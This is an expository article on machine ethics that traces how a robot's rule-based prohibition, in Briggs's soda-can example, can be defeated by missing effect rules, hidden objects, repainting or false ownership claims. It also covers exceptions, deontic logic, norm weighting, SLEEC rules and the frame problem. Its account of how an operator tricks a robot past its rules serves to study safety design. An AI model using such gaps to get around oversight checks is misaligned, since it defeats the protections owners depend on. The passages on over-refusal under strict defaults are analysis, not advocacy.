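# Ethical prohibitions as rules in a robot's knowledge base, and the situations the rules miss

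## A robot with one ethical rule

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines act within moral limits. A common method is to write a limit as a rule in the machine's knowledge base, the collection of facts and rules from which the machine draws conclusions. Before acting, the machine checks the planned action against the rule and drops the action if the rule forbids it.

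*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a short 2012 conference paper by Gordon Briggs of Tufts University, gives a small example of how an ethical rule can go wrong. A robot, M1, is in a room with a few towers of soda cans, each tower a different colour. The red tower belongs to someone who is not there, and the others belong to the operator, who gives M1 its orders. M1's only ethical rule is that it must not knock over any tower its operator does not own.

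M1 accepts two kinds of orders: those that specify a result, such as "knock down the red tower", and those that specify only a movement (go straight, turn left, turn right or go backwards). When the operator orders M1 to knock down the red tower, it correctly refuses. But when the operator uses movement orders to bring M1 in front of the tower and then tells it to go straight, M1 drives into it.

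M1 has not malfunctioned. Its knowledge base still contains the rule and the fact about who owns the tower, but it has no statement that going straight will knock down whatever stands ahead. M1 is hypothetical, so the example is not evidence of how often real robots fail this way. It does show that a robot can have a correct prohibition, apply it without error, and still do what it forbids.

### What M1 has in its knowledge base

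Writing out part of M1's knowledge base helps show exactly where M1 fails. Briggs gives no formulas, so the table uses one simple way to write them. M1 has the first four lines but lacks the fifth.

| Line | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red object is a tower. | tower(red) |
| 2 | The operator does not own the red object. | ¬owns(operator, red) |
| 3 | Knocking down a tower destroys it. | ∀x (tower(x) → destroys(knock_down(x), x)) |
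| 4 | Any action that destroys a tower the operator does not own is forbidden. | ∀a ∀x (tower(x) ∧ ¬owns(operator, x) ∧ destroys(a, x) → forbidden(a)) |
| 5 | Going straight destroys a tower directly in front. | ∀x (tower(x) ∧ in_front(x) → destroys(go_straight, x)) |

Words such as "tower", "owns" and "destroys" are predicates. A predicate stands for a property of one thing or a relation between several. For example, tower(red) means that the red object is a tower, and owns(operator, red) would mean that the operator owns it. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". Lines 1 and 2 are facts about particular things, and the other three lines are rules that apply to anything that meets their conditions.

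Inference means deriving new statements from stored ones. M1 does this by modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". Suppose the operator says "knock down the red tower". M1 substitutes "red" for x in line 3, finds in line 1 that the red object is a tower, and concludes that knocking it down would destroy it. All three conditions of line 4 now hold, since the red object is a tower, the operator does not own it, and the planned action would destroy it. M1 derives forbidden(knock_down(red)) and refuses.

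Line 4 could also forbid going straight, but only if M1 first derived that going straight destroys the red tower. M1 can't derive this because the action go_straight appears nowhere in the first four lines. M1 treats an action as allowed unless it can derive that the action is forbidden, so it goes straight. With line 5 added and the fact in_front(red) from its camera, M1 would refuse.

Line 4 is a prohibition rule. It states which actions or outcomes are forbidden and under what conditions. Lines 3 and 5 are effect rules, which describe what an action changes in the world and under what conditions. Effect rules have no ethical content, so even a robot built to demolish towers would need line 5.

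Effect rules are easy to leave out without noticing. *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics* (Blackson, 2019) describes a "public safety machine" on a bridge above a runaway train. The machine could save five people on the track by throwing a bystander in front of the train, but it has a prohibition against killing innocent bystanders. It infers that the plan would kill one person, so the prohibition rules the plan out. Blackson lists the machine's beliefs, including that a human is standing next to it, that this human is an innocent bystander, and that throwing the human onto the track would save the five. No belief on the list connects the throw with the bystander's death. Human readers make that connection at once, so they can overlook that the machine would need a rule stating that the throw kills the bystander.

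Facts need the same care, because Blackson treats the knowledge base as the machine's view of how things are, and that view can be mistaken. In his example, a machine sees a white object under a red light and, with no reason to suspect the light, reasonably stores the false proposition that the object is red. In the soda-can room, where M1 identifies a tower's owner by its colour, one such entry is enough to get the wrong tower protected.

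### After the first repair

Briggs acknowledges that line 5 is easy to write. He then asks whether M1 would need other rules, and describes two more situations.

If the red tower stands immediately behind a green one, M1's camera cannot see it. The camera supplies in_front(green), and line 5 then implies that going straight will destroy the green tower. The operator owns that tower, so M1 may proceed, and it drives through the green cans and into the red ones. M1 lacks the fact that the red tower is there. Its effect rule is also too narrow, since line 5 covers only the tower directly in front and not what the robot hits next.

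A neighbouring tower could also topple into the red one. The operator can then destroy the red tower without any trick with movement orders, by telling M1 to "Knock down the green tower", which the operator owns. M1 will obey even if it can see every tower and has the correct owner for each, because line 3 describes only what knocking down a tower does to that tower. To refuse correctly, M1 would need a rule about where falling cans land, which depends on the height of the tower, the gap to the next one and the direction of the push.

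The problem gets worse as the robot learns to do more. Briggs mentions moving towers, throwing objects and repainting towers. Repainting is the worst of the three because M1 uses colour to tell who owns a tower. Painting the red tower green does no damage, but afterwards M1 may take it for one of the operator's. Briggs imagines an "inventive evil mastermind" who searches for differences between what the robot's actions can physically cause and what the robot can derive from its rules. The same differences can also lead to accidents. They arise from what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of stating, and of computing in time, what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

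Coverage is the extent to which a robot's rules, facts and predictions together give the right verdict in the situations where a prohibition is at stake. It is a property of the whole collection, so M1's coverage grew when line 5 was added, even though line 4 did not change.

The right verdict can also be to allow an action. Blackson points out that an easy way to build a machine whose actions are never wrong is to build one that never acts. M1 could protect the red tower by refusing every order to move, but it would then give the wrong verdict whenever the operator wanted one of the other towers knocked down, and its coverage would be poor.

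### Why only one rule

The robots that people worry about carry weapons or work in hospitals, but Briggs used soda cans to keep the ethical rule simple. Briggs started from two earlier studies of when lethal force against a person is acceptable. That question has no simple formal answer, at least for soldiers, because it depends on the circumstances, the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a robot with such a rule set did wrong, an observer would have trouble telling whether the fault lay in its ethical reasoning or in the information it reasoned from.

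Briggs therefore reduces the robot's ethics to a single rule. He first considers a flat ban on harming humans, which would already be easy to state, then replaces humans with cans to simplify the robot's perception and reasoning as well. With only a one-line rule to apply, a perfect ethical reasoner is trivial to build. As in a controlled experiment, this holds one component fixed, so any wrong act must come from the mechanisms that form the reasoner's inputs.

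Line 5 is a rule in the same knowledge base as the prohibition, and M1 would use the same kind of inference on both. Its absence can therefore be counted as a failure of ethical reasoning, and one could argue that the line between reasoner and inputs is drawn to suit the conclusion. Wherever that line is drawn, the two rules require different work. Whoever writes the prohibition has to think about ownership and permission, while whoever writes line 5 has to think about aluminium cans and the width of the robot, and perfecting the prohibition does not help with line 5. A more serious limit is that Briggs stipulates that the reasoner is perfect. The example assumes that the one rule is the right rule, and does not address, say, an owner who would be glad to see the red tower go.

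Cans are also more practical for experiments. Briggs remarks in a footnote that realistic data on robots using lethal force against people is "a bit tricky" to get. Towers of cans can be built in a laboratory, and a later experiment used them. *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, which Briggs and Matthias Scheutz published in Scientific American in January 2017, describes that experiment, done at the Tufts robotics laboratory that Scheutz directs. Test subjects had to order a NAO, a humanoid robot 23 inches tall, to knock down three towers of cans in coloured paper. For one group, the robot protested when it came to the red tower, which it claimed to have built, and 12 of the 23 people in that group left the tower standing. Everyone in the group that met no protest had it knocked down. The experiment tested how people responded, and the robot had no rule against knocking down the red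 tower. It did so when ordered a fourth time.

### What other systems took as given

Briggs criticized the machine ethics of his day because every system he cited assumed that the robot already had the morally relevant details, such as whether a soldier was surrendering or whether the robot's squad mates were in danger.

The clearest case among the works he cites is *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006). The paper proposes that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, which has operators for what an agent ought to do. Its example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could end a patient's life support without authorization in order to harvest organs for five others, and the other could delay another patient's costly pain medication to save money. The paper grades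 the four combinations of the robots' conduct from best to worst and considers four candidate ethical codes. A theorem prover can then establish that only one of the codes guarantees the best outcome.

The logic is sound, but the actions enter it as the symbols "term" and "delay", with their outcomes already attached. It doesn't cover how a robot would recognise that pulling a particular plug amounts to "term", and M1 got the equivalent question wrong about going straight. Bringsjord and colleagues do leave room for such knowledge, since their method combines the formulas for the ethical code with a set of general truths about the world and a set of specific facts about the workplace, such as the floor plan of the hospital. They expect the three sets to total no more than four million formulas. The proof doesn't cover where the formulas come from or whether they are true at a given time.

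Their strict default, under which a robot acts only if it can prove the action is permissible, would help M1 up to a point. The robot would not go straight merely because no rule forbade it. It would have to prove that going straight is permissible, which requires premises about what lies ahead. If it had the false premise that nothing lies ahead, the proof would still succeed, and the result for the red tower would be the same.

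Later work often kept the arrangement, sometimes openly. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) discusses ETHAN, an agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they violate. The researchers used model checking, an exhaustive automatic search through a program's possible behaviours, to verify that ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. A separate planner supplies the plans, already annotated with the principles they affect. For M1, the plan "go straight" would have to be labelled "destroys someone else's property" in advance, and working out that label is the hard part.

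*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports a similar test of a consequence engine, a component that models the outcomes of possible actions and selects among them. To check the engine on its own, the researchers gave it four abstract actions and had a test program return random outcomes, in which a human or the robot ended up in a hole or a collision. The model checker explored every combination. Because the outcomes were arbitrary, the result shows how the engine selects actions whatever outcomes it is given, but not whether a predicted outcome would come true. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) states that such methods assess the choices an agent makes given its beliefs about its environment, not what actually happens there.

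*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) surveyed the systems that researchers had described in enough detail to classify. About 36% took their input as cases written in logic, 30% as natural or structured language, 21% as numbers and 34% as data from real or simulated sensors. A few systems took more than one kind. Only 27% processed their input automatically, and for the rest a person had to prepare it by hand in some way. Briggs's "all" referred to the handful of studies he cited. It would be too strong for the field as a whole, but it describes the usual practice well.

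### From the camera to the wheels

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) call the problem M1 ran into the interface challenge. A machine executes primitive actions, such as dialling a number, but moral rules concern types of action under a morally relevant description, such as reporting a risk of self-harm. The same movement can fit several descriptions. For example, moving a finger may also be pulling a trigger and committing murder. In their design, GRACE, one module works out which types of action are permissible, and another, the Guard, checks whether the primitive action about to happen belongs to a permissible type. They acknowledge that this check is difficult when the outcome of an action is uncertain, and they have not yet evaluated the full design.

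Some recent systems omit most of this. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for robot arms that computes a risk score from the text of a task description and moves the arm to a safe pose if the score is too high. It judged 72–73% of its test descriptions correctly. Even if it had judged them all correctly, this approach would not have saved the red tower, because the words "go straight" are the same whether or not a tower stands ahead.

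For a prohibition to work in the soda-can room, then, the robot has to get through five steps in order:

1. **Perceive.** The sensors register that there are towers, and where they stand.
2. **Identify.** The robot matches each tower to an entry in its knowledge base, and so to an owner. An operator who lies about the colour or the owner attacks this step.
3. **Predict.** The effect rules, or whatever the robot has in their place, give the consequences of the planned action.
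4. **Check the rule.** The robot compares those consequences with the prohibition.
5. **Act.** The robot carries out the action or refuses it.

M1 fails at the third step, though it carries out the fourth without error. With the hidden tower, the failure begins at the first step. In both cases, the fourth step receives a description in which nothing forbidden happens, and it has no other description to compare it with.

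A robot can respond correctly to a movement order if someone has built in the steps for doing so. Before obeying an order, the NAO robots in the Tufts laboratory checked whether they knew how to carry it out, whether they were able to, whether they could do it now, whether their role obliged them to, and whether it would violate an ethical or other norm, including one against needless damage to the robot itself. When one of them was ordered to walk forward near the edge of a table, its sonar detected no support ahead, and it declined. This is M1's situation with the missing line added, but only for one movement and one hazard. Briggs and Scheutz add that the robot could detect only hazards directly ahead, and that such checks rely on explicit knowledge of many social and causal concepts.

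## Writing the prohibition

M1's prohibition, line 4 of its knowledge base, covers only towers. A robot in a house or a warehouse would need something wider, such as "do not destroy property your operator does not own". Changing one predicate in line 4 gives a first version:

∀a ∀x (property(x) ∧ ¬owns(operator, x) ∧ destroys(a, x) → forbidden(a))

As logic this is fine, but M1 can't use it until somebody has decided what "destroys", "property" and "owns" mean.

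### Destroying, property and owning

Line 3 stipulated that knocking down a tower destroys it, even though the fall may not dent any of the cans. If "destroys" means that an object existed before the action and doesn't exist after it, M1 destroys the tower but none of the cans. Another definition would count an object as destroyed when its owner can't get it back in its earlier condition with reasonable effort or expense. Under that definition, a crushed can is destroyed, but a tower that takes a minute to rebuild is not. Both definitions are defensible, but the act that Briggs's rule forbids destroys the tower only under the first.

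The predicate also covers only damage caused by something M1 does, so M1 breaks no rule if it stands by while another robot drives through the red tower. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which Bringsjord and colleagues quote as part of a simple ethical code, also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A similar clause about property would require M1 to guard the tower, and M1 would need facts about what everyone else in the room is about to do.

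"Property" is better defined as anything somebody owns than as every physical object. In logic, x is property if ∃y owns(y, x), where ∃y means "there is some y". Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of a trash-collecting robot that should discard an empty soda can but not an unopened one or a cherished photograph. The operator doesn't own the litter, so a rule that counted litter as property would stop the robot from doing its job.

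The last term to define is "owns". Tan and colleagues point out that the law often treats ownership as a collection of rights and duties, which different people can hold in different circumstances. For example, someone who rents a tower for a week may be allowed to move it but not to crush it. This prohibition concerns the right to destroy an object or let others destroy it, so from here on "owns" means having that right. Their system has a single ownership relation, and they leave borrowing and the separate rights and duties to future work.

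### Adding the exceptions

An exception is a condition that lifts a rule which would otherwise apply. The obvious one is consent. The owner of the red tower may be glad to see it go, but telling M1 so achieves nothing under the first version of the rule. In classical logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already followed, so M1 would still derive that it must not knock the tower down. The exception has to go into the rule as a further condition:

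∀a ∀x (property(x) ∧ ¬owns(operator, x) ∧ destroys(a, x) ∧ ¬consents(owner(x), a, x) → forbidden(a))

M1 now needs facts about who agreed to what. The predicate includes the action because permission to dismantle a tower isn't permission to crush the cans. A full version would also include a time, since owners change their minds. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) treats permissions as norms that can generally override obligations. Its example is an employee whose duty to go to work each weekday lapses when he requests a day off. An owner's consent would override M1's duty to leave the tower alone in the same way.

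The prohibition needs no new condition for abandonment, because once the owner has given the tower up, nobody owns it and it is no longer property. But M1's knowledge base still has the old entry that, for example, Dana owns the red tower. If M1 adds the statement that nobody owns it, the two entries contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. A person or program has to delete the old entry, and needs evidence that Dana has given the tower up and isn't just absent, as the owner is in Briggs's room.

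The term owner(x) assumes that each object has exactly one owner, so it doesn't work for joint ownership. The condition ¬owns(operator, x) causes a worse problem. If the operator and Dana own the red tower together, this condition is false, the prohibition doesn't apply, and the operator can have the tower destroyed without asking Dana. An operator could even lift the prohibition by falsely claiming to own the tower, because Tan and colleagues' system records both people as owners when two people claim the same object. The condition should instead be that someone other than the operator owns the object and has not consented.

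An emergency needs the most new knowledge. Suppose the red tower blocks the only way to a person who has collapsed. To apply an emergency exception, M1 would have to know that the person is in danger, that driving through the tower would help, and that nothing less destructive would help as much. It would need effect rules for the rescue and for every alternative, whereas consent required facts about one action only. With all the changes made, the rule is:

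∀a ∀x ∀y (owns(y, x) ∧ y ≠ operator ∧ destroys(a, x) ∧ ¬consents(y, a, x) ∧ ¬emergency(a, x) → forbidden(a))

Much now depends on how M1 handles the sign ¬. In classical logic, M1 would have to prove that Dana has not consented, and people rarely announce that they haven't consented to something. Without the proof, M1 could not derive that the action is forbidden, and it would drive on. Every exception added to the rule would make the prohibition weaker. Logic programs usually avoid this through negation as failure, which counts "not P" as true whenever the program can't prove P. M1 then makes different mistakes depending on which fact is missing:

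| Fact missing from the knowledge base | What M1 assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has consented. | She hasn't. | M1 refuses an order it could have obeyed. |
| Dana has abandoned the tower. | She still owns it. | M1 refuses to clear away rubbish. |
| Dana is a co-owner. | The operator is the only owner. | M1 destroys her tower. |
| There is an emergency. | There isn't. | The tower stays up and the person gets no help. |

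Of these gaps, only omitting the owner from the knowledge base makes Dana lose her tower, so the ownership facts need the most care. Omitting an emergency, however, is worse for people.

People also leave out exceptions when they give instructions. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" but means only while they are using it. Their system assumes such conditions may be missing, so it narrows a stated ban to exclude objects the robot already has permission to handle. It can also build rules from permissions for particular objects. In a simulation with 20 blocks whose owners the robot knew, these rules were right 99.5% of the time when the robot had the permissions for every block, and 78.7% of the time when it had them for a quarter. Allowing everything would have been right 58.3% of the time.

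### Forbidding an action or an outcome

Tan and colleagues write their prohibitions in a shorter form:

`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

This rule forbids the robot to throw away anything owned by a person or other agent that the system is aware of. "Trash" is one of the robot's own actions, so the robot can check the rule by looking up whether the object has an owner, without predicting anything. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it is tracking, the rule evaluates to 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that value is above an obedience threshold that the user has set, and otherwise throws it away.

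This form would not help M1 much, because it links each prohibited action to a target object, and "go straight" has no target. A programmer would have to add a clause forbidding M1 to go straight when someone else's tower is in front, then more clauses for reversing, turning and throwing. To write each clause, the programmer would first have to work out how that action could damage a tower.

Blackson attaches the prohibition to the outcome instead: "If I kill a human and the human is an innocent bystander, then false." This is an integrity constraint, a condition that a plan must not violate. It is part of a model of an agent based on logic programming. Blackson illustrates the model with an example from Robert Kowalski's *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, in which a fox wants the cheese in a crow's beak. The fox believes that it will have the cheese if it is near the cheese and picks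 it up, that it will be near the cheese if the crow drops it, that the crow will drop it if the crow sings, and that the crow will sing if the fox praises it. The fox reasons backwards from this goal to a plan to praise the crow and pick up the cheese. An agent with a prohibition then reasons forwards from each plan to its consequences and drops any plan that leads to "false".

Line 4 and the longer rule with the exceptions both already forbid an outcome. Written as a constraint, the longer rule would end in "false" instead of forbidden(a). Either form covers driving, throwing and any action M1 learns later, which a list of forbidden actions can't do. But M1 still needs line 5 to reject "go straight", because the prohibition relies on the effect rules to identify which actions cause the outcome.

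Forbidding outcomes is still an improvement on listing forbidden actions. With 20 actions and five kinds of protected object, the list could need 100 clauses. Forbidding the outcomes takes five constraints plus a shared set of effect rules for the 20 actions.

The fox example also shows why the effect rules that matter for ethics tend to be missing. Without the rule that praise makes the crow sing, the fox has no plan, so a programmer who forgot that rule would find out at the first test. But the fox can get the cheese without any rule about what the crow loses, so a programmer could leave that rule out and not notice.

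### Obligation operators

Bringsjord and colleagues write norms with special operators. In standard deontic logic, ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. P is forbidden if its opposite ought to be the case (○¬P) and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬○¬P). Two of the axioms are:

- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be the case, then Q ought to be the case too.
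- ○P → ¬○¬P. If P ought to be the case, its opposite ought not to be.

These formulas don't mention who has the duty. If the red tower ought to stay standing, something has gone wrong whether M1, the operator or a draught brings it down. For robots, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which can express that an agent "sees to it that P" and that the agent ought to do so. They use it to formalise the First Law: if a state of affairs would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that it does not come about. For M1, "would injure a human" becomes "would destroy someone else's property". The logic's operators don't remove the need for line 5 either.

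They do make it possible to express duties that arise after a violation. Once M1 has driven through the red tower, it should presumably tell Dana, and line 4 has no way to express that. Standard deontic logic runs into trouble here too, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues give his paradox in a hospital version:

1. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery: ○s.
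2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he is going to: ○(s → t).
3. If Jones doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to: ¬s → ○¬t.
4. Jones doesn't perform it: ¬s.

This situation is possible. But by the first axiom, statement 2 gives ○s → ○t, which with statement 1 yields ○t. Statements 3 and 4 yield ○¬t. Jones therefore ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which contradicts the second axiom. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt them for machines. They list the problem among the threats to their approach, because robots will work with people who don't always do what they ought to.

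### What silence means

Tan and colleagues' robot, like M1, treats an action as allowed if no rule forbids it. Their simulation gives some idea of how many mistakes this default causes while rules are missing. Of the 20 blocks, 15 had owners. A robot with no rules, ordered to throw away everything unless a norm forbade it, would make 15 mistakes. A robot that started with no rules but learned from corrections as it went made 6.32 on average.

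Under the strict default of Bringsjord and colleagues, the robot must instead prove that an action is permitted before taking it. The two defaults differ when the robot can prove neither that an action P is forbidden (○¬P) nor that it is permitted (¬○¬P). Without line 5, M1 can prove neither whenever it is ordered to go straight, so under the strict default it would stay where it is.

M1 would also refuse the operator's order to turn left in an empty corner, unless it could prove that turning left destroys nothing there. This is over-refusal, which means declining a permissible action. Bringsjord and colleagues would have the robot stop and consult human overseers whenever its automated reasoning gives no verdict. In the soda-can room, though, the nearest human is the operator, who may be trying to get the tower knocked down, so the robot would have to ask someone else. A robot that has to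 ask before every turn is also not much use. A designer could limit the strict default to actions that might bring M1 into contact with something, but the robot would again need effect rules to identify those actions.

### When two rules conflict

An emergency can also be modeled as a conflict between the prohibition and a second rule, a duty to help people in danger. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which an agent has two obligations and can't meet both. In standard deontic logic, a single such conflict makes everything obligatory.

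*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) sorts conflicts between rules by how the behaviours they govern overlap. An order to knock down the red tower conflicts directly with a ban on knocking it down. An order to knock down the green tower conflicts indirectly with a ban on knocking down towers, because knocking down the green tower entails knocking down a tower. An order to clear the floor intersects with a ban on destroying Dana's property, because they conflict only if something of Dana's is on the floor. Intersecting conflicts are easy to miss because each rule looks harmless to the person writing it.

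Kasenberg and Scheutz resolve conflicts between norms by giving each norm a weight. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't injure humans or allow them to be injured (40,000). At each time step, the robot may suspend any norm, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. It calculates which course of action has the lowest expected total penalty, counting later penalties slightly less than earlier ones.

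In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor. Vacuuming it would damage the robot, but leaving it could injure a person, who has a 0.125 probability of changing rooms at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot vacuums it.

In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone, and then leave the glass alone. The penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, where 0.99 is the discount for acting one step later and 0.8 is the probability that the call is still going on. The penalty for leaving the room dirty permanently is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and doesn't touch the glass.

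Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand, and one objection is that nobody can say why an injury should count 40,000 and not 4,000. This hardly matters in the first scenario, because any weight above 1,592 gives the same result. The result of the warning scenario, however, also depends on the discount factor, which has no obvious moral meaning. If it were 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the room dirty would count 200, the warning plan would total 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

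Another objection is that weights let the robot trade anything off against anything else. A permanently dirty room has a penalty of 100, the same as a one-in-400 risk of injuring someone, so the robot would accept any smaller risk to keep the room clean. A strict ranking, in which no amount of dirt outweighs any risk of injury, would prevent this. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention such a ranking as an alternative for future work. But a robot with this ranking might never clean, because almost everything it does near people carries some risk.

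In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) compare a strict and a weighted version of the same norm. A simulated robot patrols a warehouse and should avoid entering a square where a person is standing. The planner treats such moves as illegal in the strict version and adds a penalty set by the user in the weighted one. In one layout the robot goes around people if the penalty is above 4, but in another, where the detour is longer, the penalty has to be above 8, so a robot with a penalty of 6 would respect people's space only in the first. Jones and Wray consider this reasonable for a courtesy, which shouldn't delay other work too much. It would be less reasonable for the red tower, since the operator could get M1 to drive through it by making the detour long enough.

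The method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz tested it with at most four. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every result of every action. The 5,001 depends on the probability of 0.125 as much as on the 40,000, and a robot in a real building would have to estimate that probability and the chance that glass on the floor injures anyone.

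### Rules with "unless" clauses

Another way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rule in order, each with its own response. Townsend and colleagues proposed this form in 2022 for what they called SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), each "unless" clause pre-empts the original response and imposes another. A rule for M1 could read:

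When the operator orders M1 to knock down a tower, M1 does so unless the tower belongs to someone else who has not consented. In that case, M1 refuses and explains why.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, show how to translate such rules into ordinary logic. Their example is a care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. The same method turns M1's rule into three:

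- order ∧ ¬other_owner → knock_down
- order ∧ other_owner ∧ ¬consent → refuse ∧ explain
- order ∧ other_owner ∧ consent → knock_down

The words "in which case" are essential. Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P", which implies nothing about what happens if Q is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she joins remotely from Rome. Likewise, "M1 knocks down the tower unless someone else owns it" does not forbid M1 from knocking down Dana's tower.

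Each clause also needs a fact that the robot can obtain. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the SLEEC language, in which conditions refer to "measures", values that the system can supply immediately. The rules for ALMI, an assistive robot, represent the principle of human autonomy as a yes-or-no measure of whether the person assents. One clause stops the robot from calling emergency support without that assent. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), which presents the ALMI rules, describes a process in which designers compare the rules with the robot's capabilities and revise either until they fit. If they can't be made to fit, it describes a compliant robot as infeasible. M1 would fail this comparison at "consent" unless it could find out what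 Dana wants. Software can also check a set of SLEEC rules for conflicts, but M1's rule would pass such a check and still wouldn't cover the order to go straight, because only an order to knock down a tower triggers it.

"Highly distressed" is harder to measure than assent, because distress comes in degrees. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. In their version of the curtain rule, the user gives each kind of clothing a value, such as 0.4 for a T-shirt and 0.5 for trousers, and counts as dressed if the clothes they are wearing total at least 0.8. For distress, the robot sorts the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into three overlapping levels each. Rules assign low, medium or high distress to each of the 81 combinations, and the robot averages the results, giving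 more weight to the rules that best fit the readings. In the worked example, the score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have kept the curtains closed, so hand-picked numbers are a problem here too. Assadi and Inverardi leave out the detailed arithmetic and report no trial with a robot. They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if … then … else if", in which the order of the conditions matters. If a programmer copied M1's conditions in their original order, the chain would begin "if the operator orders it, knock down the tower", and the robot would obey the order without checking the owner. Their curtain rule avoids this because they rewrote the conditions so that the chain first checks whether the user is dressed.

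Degrees of truth would suit "destroys" better than "owns". A can may be slightly dented or completely flat, and a rule could set a limit somewhere in between. The 0.75 for Alexis's wallet is a probability, since the wallet either belongs to Alexis or it doesn't. If M1 stored probabilities and degrees of truth in the same way, it could treat a tower that is probably Dana's as only partly hers.

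## Predicting what an action will do

Line 5 of M1's knowledge base, the rule that going straight destroys a tower directly in front, says nothing about time. But a tower that stands now may not stand after M1 has moved, and M1 has to reason about both moments before it acts. The situation calculus is a form of logic made for this. In it, S₀ is the starting situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Facts that can change carry the situation as an extra argument, so standing(red, S₀) means that the red tower is standing at the start. Line 5 becomes:

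∀x ∀s (tower(x) ∧ in_front(x, s) → ¬standing(x, do(go_straight, s)))

To connect this with the prohibition, M1 also needs a definition. An action destroys a tower if the tower is standing before the action and not after it:

∀a ∀x ∀s (tower(x) → (destroys(a, x, s) ↔ standing(x, s) ∧ ¬standing(x, do(a, s))))

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". When the operator orders M1 to go straight while the red tower is in front of it, the effect rule implies that the tower won't be standing afterwards. The tower is standing now, so going straight would destroy it, which the prohibition forbids.

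### Stating what stays the same

Suppose the red tower is on M1's left, and the operator gives two orders at once: turn left, then go straight. M1 has an effect rule that whatever was on its left will be in front after the turn, but it accepts both orders anyway. No rule tells M1 that turning leaves towers standing, so it can't derive that the red tower will still be standing when it starts to go straight. By the definition above, M1 can destroy only a tower that is standing. The missing statement is:

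∀x ∀s (standing(x, s) → standing(x, do(turn_left, s)))

Statements about what an action does not change, like this one, are called frame axioms. If ownership can change too, M1 needs another frame axiom to conclude that a left turn does not make the operator the owner of the red tower. Without that axiom, M1 could look again after the turn, but this works only if it never has to judge a plan in advance.

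John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. Most actions don't change most facts, so nearly every pairing of an action with a fact needs its own frame axioms. One axiom states that the fact stays true if it was true, and another that it stays false if it was false. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, therefore put the total at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F changeable facts. M1 has five actions, "knock down" and the four movements. If the changeable facts about a tower are whether it is standing, red, in front of M1 and owned by the operator, M1 needs up to 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 frame axioms. Each axiom is trivial to write, but somebody has to think of them all, and a robot with 100 actions and 100 changeable facts needs up to 20,000.

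One general rule that facts stay as they are unless something changes them would need an open list of exceptions. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a statement never removes a conclusion. *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. The rule fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. That exception would matter to M1, which tells owners apart by colour.

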